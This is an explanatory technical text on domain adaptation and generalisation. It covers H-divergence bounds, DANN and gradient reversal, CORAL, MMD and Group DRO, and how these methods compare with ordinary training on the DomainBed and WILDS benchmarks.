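$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(P_S, P_T) = 2 \sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \Big|\Pr_{x\sim P_S}[h(x)=1] - \Pr_{x\sim P_T}[h(x)=1]\Big|$$

The divergence runs from 0, when no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ responds differently to the two domains, to 2, when some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ separates them perfectly. It considers only classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ because a divergence over every possible set of inputs could not be estimated from a finite sample, and it would count differences that no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ could detect.

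The $\mathcal{H}$-divergence is easy to approximate. Label every source input 0 and every target input 1, take equal numbers of each, and train a classifier to tell them apart. Let $\varepsilon$ be its error rate, which is the average of its error rates on the two domains. It outputs 1 on a share of target inputs equal to one minus its target error, and on a share of source inputs equal to its source error. The difference between these shares is $1 - 2\varepsilon$, so the estimate, known as the proxy distance, is

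$$\hat d = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

If the classifier does no better than chance, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the proxy distance is 0. If it is wrong 5% of the time, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the proxy distance is 1.8, close to the maximum.

The proxy is useful for comparing domains but not for predicting error rates. A trained classifier may not be the best one in $\mathcal{H}$, so the proxy is a lower bound on the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence is in turn a lower bound on the divergence in the theorem. A guarantee would need an upper bound. The resulting limit on the target error can also be too high to be informative. With a proxy of 1.8, the divergence term alone is 0.9, which puts the limit at 90% or more, while guessing gives an error of 50%.

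In their 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues illustrated the bound with a program that tags words by part of speech. They trained it on 100 labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared three representations of each word and its context: the original 3 million yes-or-no features, a random projection of these down to 200 numbers, and 200 numbers from structural correspondence learning, a method that looks for features playing similar roles in both kinds of text.

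| Representation | Training loss | Proxy distance | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

With the original features, a classifier could tell the two kinds of text apart about 95% of the time. The random projection hid the domain nearly as well as structural correspondence learning did, but it also lost much of the information needed for tagging, so the tagging error more than doubled. A good representation therefore needs both a low training loss and a low proxy distance. Ben-David and colleagues suggested training a representation to minimise a combination of the two, which is what DANN does.

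### The parts of DANN and their objective

Ganin and colleagues build the network from three parts. Their feature extractor is the featuriser $\phi$, with parameters $\theta_\phi$, and their label predictor is the classifier $w$, with parameters $\theta_w$. DANN adds a domain classifier $c$, with parameters $\theta_c$. It takes the features $\phi(x)$ and outputs the probability that $x$ came from the target domain.

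There are two losses. The label loss $L_y$ is the usual one, and only source examples contribute to it because only they have labels. The domain loss $L_d$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that $c$ gave to the correct domain, and all examples contribute to it. A domain classifier that always answers "50%" has a domain loss of 0.69. With $n$ source and $n'$ target examples, the objective is

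$$E(\theta_\phi,\theta_w,\theta_c) = \frac1n\sum_{\text{source}} L_y\ -\ \lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{\text{source}} L_d + \frac1{n'}\sum_{\text{target}} L_d\right)$$

and training looks for

$$\min_{\theta_\phi,\,\theta_w}\ \max_{\theta_c}\ E(\theta_\phi,\theta_w,\theta_c)$$

The domain loss has a minus sign in front of it, so maximising $E$ over $\theta_c$ makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible. Minimising $E$ over $\theta_\phi$ makes the features good for predicting the label and bad for predicting the domain. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two aims, and setting $\lambda = 0$ is equivalent to ordinary training.

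Group DRO is also a minimax problem, but its inner maximum has a simple answer, which is to put all the weight on the worst group. In DANN the inner maximum is the training of another neural network. Nobody can solve it exactly, so training alternates or combines small steps for all three parts. In the image experiments, one step went as follows:

1. Draw 128 images, half from the source domain with labels and half from the target domain without labels.
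2. Compute the features of all 128, the label loss on the source half and the domain loss on everything.
3. Change $\theta_w$ to lower the label loss.
4. Change $\theta_c$ to lower the domain loss.
5. Change $\theta_\phi$ to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss.

The domain classifier plays no part after training. The final model is $w \circ \phi$, the same size as an ERM model.

The link to the theorem depends on the domain classifier being flexible enough. If $c$ is too simple, it can miss domain information that $w$ could respond to. Ganin and colleagues therefore require that $c$ can represent every function that $w$ can. For most image tasks, they used a domain classifier with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, a choice they call arbitrary.

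### The gradient reversal layer

Step 5 pulls the features in two directions. Write $z = \phi(x)$ for the features of a source example. The gradient that reaches them is

$$\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial z}\ -\ \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial z}$$

For a target example only the second part remains. Backpropagation carries this gradient on to the parameters of the feature extractor, which gives the update

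$$\theta_\phi \leftarrow \theta_\phi - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_\phi} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_\phi}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the learning rate. Standard software would add the two gradients instead of subtracting one from the other. The features would then become easier to sort by domain, which is the opposite of the goal.

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved this with a *gradient reversal layer* between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer returns its input unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the backward pass. (The later paper has it multiply by $-1$ and puts $\lambda$ in the objective.) The layer has no trainable parameters. It lets an ordinary gradient descent program carry out steps 3 to 5 in a single backward pass, so a programmer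 can add DANN to almost any network with a few lines of code.

A small case shows what the reversed gradient does. Suppose the domain classifier is a logistic regression, $c(z) = \sigma(u\cdot z + b)$, where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Let $d$ be 0 for source examples and 1 for target examples. The gradient of the domain loss is then

$$\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial z} = (c(z) - d)\,u$$

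For a target image that $c$ rates 90% likely to be from the target, the gradient is $-0.1u$. Ordinary descent would move the image's features in the direction of $u$, making them look even more like target features. Reversal moves them the other way, towards the source. It moves the features of a source image that $c$ rates 10% likely to be from the target in the direction of $u$, towards the target. The two domains therefore approach each other along the direction that the classifier was using to separate them. The classifier then has to find another direction, and the process repeats. If no direction separates the domains, the best choice of $u$ is zero, so the reversed gradient is zero too.

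By the same formula, the push shrinks to $0.001u$ when $c$ is 99.9% sure and correct, so the features receive the least correction when the domains are furthest apart. Ganin and Lempitsky tried a remedy from generative adversarial networks, which are image generators trained against a classifier that learns to detect their output. They updated the features to lower the domain loss with the domain labels swapped, which turns $0.001u$ into $0.999u$, but saw no significant improvement.

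### The schedule for λ

Early in training the domain classifier is close to random, and its gradient is mostly noise. So Ganin and colleagues raise $\lambda$ gradually from 0 towards 1:

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1 + \exp(-10\,p)} - 1$$

where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. The increase comes early: $\lambda$ is 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point. The schedule applies only to the feature extractor. The domain classifier trains at full strength from the start, so that it learns as fast as the label predictor and gives a useful signal by the time $\lambda$ is large. Ganin and colleagues did not tune the constant 10.

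### The original experiments

Ganin and colleagues first tried DANN on a toy problem that they could plot. The source data formed two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one for each label, and the target data were similar crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the source data correctly but misclassified part of the target data, and many of its hidden units carried information about the rotation. DANN removed most of that information and classified both sets perfectly.

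The main tests used pictures of digits and traffic signs. MNIST contains handwritten digits on a plain background, and MNIST-M contains the same digits blended into patches of colour photographs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Ganin and colleagues also trained networks on synthetic images and tested them on real photographs. The synthetic images were about 500,000 numbers that they generated from computer fonts and 100,000 traffic signs from a laboratory at Lomonosov Moscow State University. The table gives accuracy on the target domain in per cent. The upper limit is the accuracy of a network trained on labelled target data, and the last column gives the share of the gap to that limit that DANN closed, calculated from the accuracies.

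| Source → target | Source only | DANN | Upper limit | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 | 56% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 | 43% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 80% |
| Synthetic signs → real signs | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 | 46% |

These large gains made the method popular, but they are less precise than reporting them to a decimal place implies. The 2014 paper had reported results on the same tasks with similar networks. On MNIST-M, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 81.5%, nearly the same gain as in the later paper but from a higher baseline. From SVHN to MNIST, it rose only from 59.2% to 71.1%, a gain of 12 points compared with 19 in the later paper. Neither paper gives error bars for the digit tasks.

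DANN did not improve on the network without adaptation when going from MNIST to SVHN, where that network got about 25% of house numbers right. Ganin and colleagues suggest an explanation based on plots of the features. A network trained on the varied SVHN images already mixed the two domains to some extent, but one trained on MNIST kept them far apart. If so, DANN can align domains that already overlap, but it may not be able to bring together ones that start far apart.

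DANN's gains on text were small. The Amazon reviews dataset has four domains (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances), which give 12 pairs of source and target, and the task is to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. DANN beat the same network without adaptation on nine pairs, tied on one and lost on two. Its average accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 76.1% for the network without adaptation.

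Another test on the reviews fits the theory less well. Ganin and colleagues replaced the raw word counts with features from a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a corrupted copy. The ordinary network's average accuracy rose from 76.1% to 80.3%, although the new features made the domains easier to tell apart. Training DANN on these features lowered the proxy distance and raised the average to 81.3%. So most of the improvement came from a change that increased the divergence. This is consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit, because the autoencoder may have lowered one of the other terms. But it means that transfer can improve without a lower proxy distance, and the random projection showed that lowering the distance is not enough to improve transfer.

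Every DANN result in this section so far used unlabelled data from the test domain. In the image tasks, half of each training batch came from that domain. For traffic signs, the unlabelled data were 31,367 real photographs. On Office, a small dataset of everyday objects, training included the test images themselves, without their labels. Accuracy on webcam pictures after training with labelled Amazon product pictures rose from 64.2% to 73.0%. These experiments test unsupervised domain adaptation, which is a different problem from generalising to a hospital that has not yet supplied any slides.

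### What changes when the target domain is missing

In domain generalisation, the domain classifier can only learn to tell the training domains apart. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang, 2021) describes the usual adaptation, in which the classifier has one output for each training domain and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct domain. With three training hospitals, a classifier that gives each hospital equal probability has a loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The gradient reversal layer works as before, but every example now contributes to the label loss because all the training domains have labels.

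Suppose the three training hospitals differ in how dark their stain is, while the fifth hospital differs from all of them in hue. The domain classifier will learn to use any feature that records darkness, and the reversed gradient will suppress that feature. Hue is the same at all three training hospitals, so the classifier cannot use it to tell them apart, and the objective does not discourage the features from depending on it.

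The original theorem doesn't justify this version of DANN. Its divergence is between source and target, and as Sicilia and colleagues note, the divergences between one source and another do not appear in it. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, supplied a bound in which they do. In the form that Sicilia and colleagues give it, the error on an unseen domain $U$ satisfies

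$$R_U(h)\ \le\ \sum_i a_i R_i(h) + \tfrac12\gamma + \tfrac12\delta + \bar\beta$$

- The $a_i$ are any fixed weights on the training domains that are non-negative and sum to one, and $R_i$ is the error on training domain $i$.
- $\gamma$ is the divergence between $U$ and the nearest mixture of the training domains.
- $\delta$ is the largest divergence between any two training domains.
- $\bar\beta$ is the weighted average of the best joint errors for $U$ paired with each training domain.

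The derivation applies the earlier bound to each training domain and averages the results. The average still contains the divergence between $U$ and each training domain. Each of these divergences is at most the divergence from $U$ to the nearest mixture plus the divergence from that mixture to the training domain, and the second term can't exceed $\delta$.

ERM lowers the training errors, and DANN lowers $\delta$. Neither method can measure $\gamma$, because measuring it requires data from the unseen domain. Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training domains matters as well as the amount of data, since a mixture of more varied domains is more likely to come close to the new domain.

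Group DRO considers the same mixtures. If the new domain is exactly a mixture of the training domains and each input has the same correct label everywhere, the model's error on the new domain is the same mixture of its training errors. Aligning the features is then unnecessary if the weights $a_i$ match those of the new domain. The $\delta$ term accounts for not knowing these weights, which Group DRO handles by lowering the largest training error. When the new domain is far from every mixture, $\gamma$ is large and neither method has a guarantee.

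DANN may even increase $\gamma$. Sicilia and colleagues point out that as the features of the training domains move together, the set of distributions near them shrinks, which can leave the unseen domain further from that set. If all three training hospitals had identical features, every mixture of them would be the same distribution, and the fifth hospital would have to match that distribution. Sicilia and colleagues propose an extension to DANN that also keeps the training domains diverse during training, and report that it improves accuracy.

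*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) extends this bound from inputs alone to inputs and labels together, so that it covers domains with different proportions of each class.

### Class-conditional DANN, CORAL and MMD

DANN can discard useful information when the proportions of the labels differ between domains. Suppose 80% of the patches from one hospital contain tumour and 20% of those from another. A feature that detects tumours perfectly then identifies the hospital correctly 80% of the time, a proxy distance of 1.2, so the reversed gradient acts to suppress it. *Class-conditional DANN* (C-DANN) avoids this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as matching the distribution of the features across domains separately for each label. Albuquerque and colleagues describe one way to do this, which is to train a domain classifier for each class.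 Among tumour patches alone, the perfect tumour feature has the same value at both hospitals, so it cannot help identify the hospital. The method needs labels in every domain it aligns, which are available in domain generalisation but not for the target domain in unsupervised domain adaptation.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, does without a domain classifier. It compares summary statistics of the features and adds the difference to the training loss as a penalty. For $D$ features with covariance matrices $C_S$ and $C_T$ in the two domains, *Deep CORAL* (2016) defines the penalty as

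$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4D^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T\rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Take two features that each have a variance of 1 in both domains, with a covariance of 0.8 in one domain and 0 in the other. The matrices differ by 0.8 in two entries, so the penalty is $1.28/16 = 0.08$. Lowering it makes the features vary together in the same way in both domains. The version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz test matches the means as well.

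*Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) combines the penalty with the label loss, because a network could otherwise reduce the penalty to zero by giving every image the same features, which would make the covariance zero in every domain. Like DANN, CORAL began as a method for unsupervised domain adaptation. For domain generalisation, *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization* (2023) averages the squared differences between covariance matrices over all pairs of training domains.

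CORAL is easier to train than DANN because it has no minimax problem, but it detects fewer differences between domains. Suppose a feature is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability in one domain and has a standard normal distribution in another. Both distributions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so CORAL treats them as identical, while a suitable domain classifier would tell them apart.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences without an adversary. It uses a kernel $k(z, z')$, a function that scores how similar two feature vectors are. For feature distributions $A$ and $B$,

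$$\text{MMD}^2(A,B) = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b)$$

where $a, a'$ are independent draws from $A$ and $b, b'$ from $B$. The result is large when examples are more similar to others from their own domain than to examples from the other domain. With the plain dot product as the kernel, MMD compares only the means. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, although small differences may be hard to detect in a small batch. The user has to choose the kernel, whereas DANN learns what to compare.

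Both penalties also have class-conditional versions. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) computes them separately within each class, just as C-DANN applies its domain classifiers separately within each class.

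## Do these methods beat ordinary training on standard image benchmarks?

On average, neither Group DRO nor DANN beat ERM in the best-known controlled test of performance on domains that supply no training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran this test with DomainBed, a software suite they built to tune, train and test many methods under the same conditions.

### Why earlier comparisons were unreliable

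Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed about a hundred papers from the previous decade and found their results hard to compare. Some researchers used a ResNet-18 and others the larger ResNet-50. Some didn't say how they chose their hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that training doesn't adjust), so they may have used the test data to choose them. On Rotated MNIST, where each domain shows digits at a different angle, researchers usually put the same 1,000 digits in every domain, so a model saw its test digits at other angles during training.

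Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned ERM carefully and compared it with the best published score on each of four datasets. ERM averaged 81.9%, and the published scores averaged 81.6%, even though they came from a different method on each dataset. On VLCS, a set of photographs, ERM reached 77.5%, while the best published score was 75.9%, from an adversarial method by Albuquerque and colleagues that extends DANN.

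ERM lost only on PACS, where it scored 85.5% against a published 87.8% for a method called Representation Self-Challenging. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran that method themselves, it scored 85.2%. That is 2.6 points below its published score, a gap larger than its published lead over ERM. This doesn't show that the published score was wrong, and the two researchers accept that a stronger implementation might do better.

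### How DomainBed works

DomainBed has seven datasets, and all of them are image classification tasks.

| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 strengths of the link between a digit's colour and its label | 2 | 70,000 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles of rotation | 10 | 70,000 |
| VLCS | 4 collections of photographs | 5 | 10,729 |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 7 | 9,991 |
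| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, everyday photographs | 65 | 15,588 |
| Terra Incognita | 4 locations of wildlife cameras | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 345 | 586,575 |

Each test leaves out one domain, trains on the others in the same dataset and measures accuracy on the one left out. There are 31 domains in total, so each algorithm has 31 tests. For the two MNIST datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained a small network from scratch. For the rest, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and varied the training images with random crops, flips and colour changes.

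They compared fourteen algorithms, including ERM, Group DRO, DANN, C-DANN, CORAL and MMD. Group DRO's groups were the training domains. For every algorithm and every test, they drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and kept the best. Then they repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, new starting weights and new splits of the data. This took 58,000 trained models, partly because one of their three ways of picking the best combination needs extra models. (Their first preprint, from July 2020, was smaller, with nine algorithms and 45,900 models.)

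The main results use training-domain validation, which selects the model with the highest accuracy on images held back from the training domains. A real user could also measure this accuracy.

### The scores

The table shows percentage accuracy on held-out domains, averaged over each dataset's domains. Standard errors over the three repetitions are in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DANN | C-DANN | CORAL |
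|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 (0.1) | 52.1 (0.0) | 51.5 (0.3) | 51.7 (0.1) | 51.5 (0.1) |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 (0.0) | 98.0 (0.0) | 97.8 (0.1) | 97.9 (0.1) | 98.0 (0.1) |
| VLCS | 77.5 (0.4) | 76.7 (0.6) | 78.6 (0.4) | 77.5 (0.1) | 78.8 (0.6) |
| PACS | 85.5 (0.2) | 84.4 (0.8) | 83.6 (0.4) | 82.6 (0.9) | 86.2 (0.3) |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 (0.3) | 66.0 (0.7) | 65.9 (0.6) | 65.8 (1.3) | 68.7 (0.3) |
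| Terra Incognita | 46.1 (1.8) | 43.2 (1.1) | 46.7 (0.5) | 45.8 (1.6) | 47.6 (1.0) |
| DomainNet | 40.9 (0.1) | 33.3 (0.2) | 38.3 (0.1) | 38.3 (0.3) | 41.5 (0.1) |
| **Average** | **66.6** | **64.8** | **66.1** | **65.6** | **67.5** |

Group DRO's average is 1.8 points below ERM's, and DomainNet accounts for 1.1 of those points. Group DRO did worse than ERM on all six DomainNet domains, by 1.3 points on infographics and up to 12.9 on paintings. Terra Incognita accounts for another 0.4, mostly because of one camera location where ERM's score had a standard error of 4.4 points. On the other five datasets, Group DRO was within 1.1 points of ERM.

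This pattern fits Sagawa and colleagues' finding that reweighting the groups has little effect on networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. PACS is small enough for networks to fit it that well. In *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026), models based on a ResNet-50 had a risk of only 0.02 to 0.05 on the PACS domains they trained on, and as much as 0.34 on a new one. DomainNet has 345 classes, so there is probably enough training loss left for the weights to change the model. If so, Group DRO had its largest effect on DomainNet, where it made the model worse.

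DANN's average is only half a point below ERM's, but its results are more mixed. It beat ERM by 1.1 points on VLCS but trailed it by 1.9 on PACS and 2.6 on DomainNet. The PACS deficit came from sketches, where DANN scored 73.5% against ERM's 79.3%, and cartoons, where it scored 77.4% against 80.8%. It was 1.7 points ahead on art.

C-DANN did no better than DANN on DomainNet and was a further point behind on PACS. Algorithms without an adversary had both the highest and the lowest averages of the fourteen, so these results don't establish that the adversary caused DANN's losses. CORAL had the highest average, and MMD had the lowest, 63.3%, after scoring only 23.4% on DomainNet.

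The averages over all seven datasets understate the differences between the methods, because two of the datasets barely separate them. Rotated MNIST is nearly solved, and on Colored MNIST thirteen of the fourteen algorithms scored between 51.4% and 52.1%. Averaged over the other five datasets, CORAL leads ERM by 1.3 points, while DANN trails it by 0.7 and Group DRO by 2.6. The study's most quoted finding, that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point, holds under training-domain validation for the seven-dataset average but not for the average over these five.

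Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant in a t-test at the 5% level. This is weak evidence that the methods are equal, because a test with three repetitions can easily miss a real difference of a point. The result also does not cover cases where a method did worse than ERM. On DomainNet, Group DRO trails ERM by more than thirty times the standard error of the difference, and DANN trails by about eighteen times. Three repetitions give only rough standard errors, but chance does not plausibly explain gaps that large. DANN's gain on VLCS is about two standard errors, so it could well be luck.

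Group DRO again scored lower than ERM on average under the study's two other ways of choosing hyperparameters. DANN scored 0.2 points higher than ERM under one and 1.0 points lower under the other.

### A larger network helped more than any method

To find out why their ERM did so well, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz retrained it with a smaller network, ResNet-18, and with and without random changes to the training images. Averaged over seven datasets, the larger network raised accuracy by 3.7 points and varying the images raised it by 0.5. The two MNIST datasets used neither network, and on the other five the larger network raised accuracy by about 5 points.

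None of the thirteen alternatives gained nearly as much over ERM. On DomainNet, ERM with the small network scored 35.3%, two points more than Group DRO with the large one. A paper that compared a new method on a ResNet-50 with an old one on a ResNet-18 could therefore report a large improvement even if the new method had no effect. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that, for networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on new domains depends mainly on ImageNet accuracy.

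### How much the negative result covers

Later papers often state the result more strongly than Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, the DomainBed results showed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that their result does not refute prior work. They argue that nobody can prove a claim such as "this algorithm does not outperform ERM" in general, because it doesn't specify the experimental setting. They showed this claim for their own datasets, networks and tuning, and leave readers to judge how relevant those are.

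*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* also questions whether the datasets are realistic. Someone who wanted to classify cartoons would do better to collect and label a few than to train only on photographs. The paper suggests medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test. The highest achievable accuracy on the benchmark datasets is unknown, so ERM may be close to the limit, or all fourteen algorithms may be equally far from it.

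The tuning may also have put Group DRO at a disadvantage. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, it clearly helped on most datasets only with early stopping or an unusually strong L2 penalty (0.1 or 1.0). DomainBed's random search included penalties only up to 0.01. The two studies used different optimisers, so these values are not strictly comparable, but DomainBed's search probably never included the kind of penalty that had made Group DRO work. DANN adds at least eight hyperparameters of its own, including the depth and width of the domain classifier, so 20 random draws cover its settings more thinly than they cover ERM's four hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that using more than 20 draws did not significantly improve results. With 100 draws on PACS, ERM scored 85.2%, no better than with 20.

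Another objection is that many of these methods can behave like ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that this happens when a method adds a penalty to the loss and the penalty is close to zero. If tuning picks such a setting, the method ties with ERM, and the tie doesn't show whether the penalty works as intended. DomainBed drew DANN's $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, so about a quarter of the draws were below 0.1.

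The ability to copy ERM can explain why a method ties with it, but not why Group DRO and DANN do worse on DomainNet. If the tuning works, such a method should not fall far behind. Yet even when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose hyperparameters with labelled images from the test domain, Group DRO scored 33.4% on DomainNet and DANN 38.3%, against 41.3% for ERM, so the best of 20 hyperparameter draws still tended to do worse than ERM. For DANN, either even a weak penalty does harm or something else in its setup lowers accuracy, such as its different optimiser settings.

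Group DRO is harder to tune down to ERM than a penalty is, because its weights compound. The paper's hyperparameter table gives a range of 0.1 to 10 for the step size $\eta_q$, while its sample code gives 0.001 to 0.1. Suppose one domain's loss stays 0.5 above another's for 5,000 training steps. Even at the smallest step size, 0.001, the harder domain ends up with $e^{0.001 \times 5000 \times 0.5} = e^{2.5} \approx 12$ times the weight of the easier one. At 0.1, it has practically all the weight. On a dataset where some domains stay harder than others throughout training, no setting in either range comes close to ERM.

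Their advice to practitioners was to use ERM, as a safe choice, or CORAL.

### Copied scores

DomainBed became a standard test, and many later papers include Group DRO and DANN in their tables without running them. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025) marks its scores for both methods as taken from earlier work. The 2021 scores also reappear in the DomainBed tables of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) and in the main comparison of *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026), where only DANN's score on PACS differs, by 0.1. Group DRO is below ERM in all these tables because they repeat the results of one experiment.

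Copying baseline scores also makes it hard to judge new methods. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* takes its baselines from the 2021 paper, but its own method starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained with AugMix, a more elaborate way of varying the training images. The new method scores 69.3% on OfficeHome, compared with 66.5% for the copied ERM baseline. Some or all of that gap could come from the better starting network.

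ERM scores vary between laboratories even under the same protocol. Besides the copied scores, Cho and colleagues list a later set of ERM results from a comparison of optimisers. The average over the five larger datasets is 63.3%, the same as in 2021, but the later score is 2.1 points higher on DomainNet, 1.7 lower on Terra Incognita and 1.3 lower on PACS. In a timing test in the same paper, ERM scored only 63.6% on OfficeHome, compared with 67.6% in the optimiser comparison. A lead of one or two points over a copied score on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method beats ERM.

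### Fresh runs

In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five of the algorithms again on PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, using 540 runs. They tested ERM, Group DRO, CORAL, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and VREx, but not DANN. IRM looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every training domain, and VREx penalises differences in loss between domains. ERM scored 65.8% on OfficeHome and 46.2% on Terra Incognita, close to its 2021 scores of 66.5% and 46.1%.

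These figures are averages over all the hyperparameters that Liu and colleagues drew, good and bad, so ERM did nearly as well without tuning as with it. The alternatives did worse without tuning. VREx averaged 57.6% on OfficeHome, far below the 66.4% it reached in 2021 after tuning. All five algorithms together averaged 60.9%, so the four alternatives averaged about six points less than ERM. On Terra Incognita the gap was about four points. These averages don't separate Group DRO from the other three alternatives, but they support describing ERM as the safe choice.

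Some newer methods beat ERM on these datasets, though often under particular conditions. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports gains over ERM on every dataset except the MNIST ones, with hyperparameters chosen using data from the test domain. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a new method beat ERM by two to four points when the pretrained network was frozen and only the layers on top were trained. When the researchers fine-tuned a whole ResNet-18 with photographs as the test domain, the new method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. This is only one test, on the easiest PACS domain, but it suggests that some methods may make up for a restriction, such as a frozen network, that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have.

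The closest thing to a second test of both Group DRO and DANN uses a different task, in which some classes are rare and the rare classes differ between domains. Yeom and colleagues reprint results that other researchers obtained on this task in 2022, using versions of five of the datasets. The scores are not comparable with DomainBed's, but the differences between methods look similar to those in DomainBed.

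| Dataset (version with rare classes) | ERM | Group DRO | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 76.3 | 76.7 | 77.5 |
| PACS | 97.1 | 97.0 | 96.5 |
| OfficeHome | 80.7 | 80.1 | 79.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 75.3 | 72.0 | 68.7 |
| DomainNet | 58.6 | 53.6 | 55.8 |

Group DRO again lost the most on DomainNet, and DANN again gained about a point on VLCS and lost nearly three on DomainNet. These were separate runs, so the 2021 pattern is less likely to be an accident of one study. However, DANN lost 6.6 points on Terra Incognita, where it had been slightly ahead in DomainBed.

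The same results include each model's accuracy on its worst domain, which is closer to what Group DRO is designed to improve. Group DRO beat ERM on this measure only on VLCS, by half a percentage point. On DomainNet, its worst-domain accuracy was 25.9%, compared with 29.4% for ERM.

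## Do they help on data from real deployments?

Group DRO and DANN still rarely beat ERM on data from hospitals, wildlife cameras and online forums. The clearest exception is Group DRO on a task where every group appears in training. Much of the evidence comes from WILDS, which Koh and colleagues built because a method that works on artificial changes, such as from cartoons to photographs, may not work on those that occur in practice.

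### What the datasets contain

Each of the ten WILDS datasets comes from a practical task and labels every example with its domain. One of them, Camelyon17, consists of tumour patches from five hospitals.

Another, iWildCam, consists of 203,029 photographs from 323 motion-activated cameras that ecologists use to monitor animals. About a third of the photographs are empty. The task is to name the species in each photograph or recognise that there is no animal. Cameras differ in lighting, angle, vegetation and which animals pass by, so a model can learn to associate a species with a place. Koh and colleagues trained on 243 cameras and tested on 48 others. They scored each species by F1, which is high only if the model finds most photographs of that species and seldom gives that label to other photographs. They then averaged these scores to get macro F1, in which a rare animal counts as much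 as a common one.

CivilComments consists of about 450,000 comments on online articles, and the task is to detect the toxic ones. Classifiers tend to treat the mention of some identities as a sign of toxicity, so they flag harmless comments. Koh and colleagues took eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White) and divided the comments that mention each one into toxic and non-toxic. This gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. The score is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

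CivilComments is the only dataset in WILDS that tests subpopulation shift alone, since all 16 of its groups appear in training. Five others, including iWildCam and Camelyon17, test domain generalisation. The remaining four combine new domains with a score for the users, regions or other subsets on which the model performs worst.

### How much of a drop comes from the shift

A model can do worse in a new domain because the data there differs from its training data or because the task is harder there. The usual comparison, between held-out data from the training domains and data from the new domain, doesn't separate these causes. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the test data fixed and change the training data.

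Their wheat dataset, where the task is to find the heads of wheat plants in pictures of fields, shows the difference this makes. A model trained on European fields scored 77.1% on new pictures from the same fields and 51.2% on fields elsewhere, an apparent drop of 26 points. The researchers then replaced some of the training pictures with half of the test pictures, keeping the training set the same size. The model trained on this new set scored 63.3% on the other half of the test pictures, where the original model scored 49.6%. So the shift accounts for about 14 points, and much of the remaining gap is probably because wheat is harder to pick out in some of the test fields, for example where it grows more densely.

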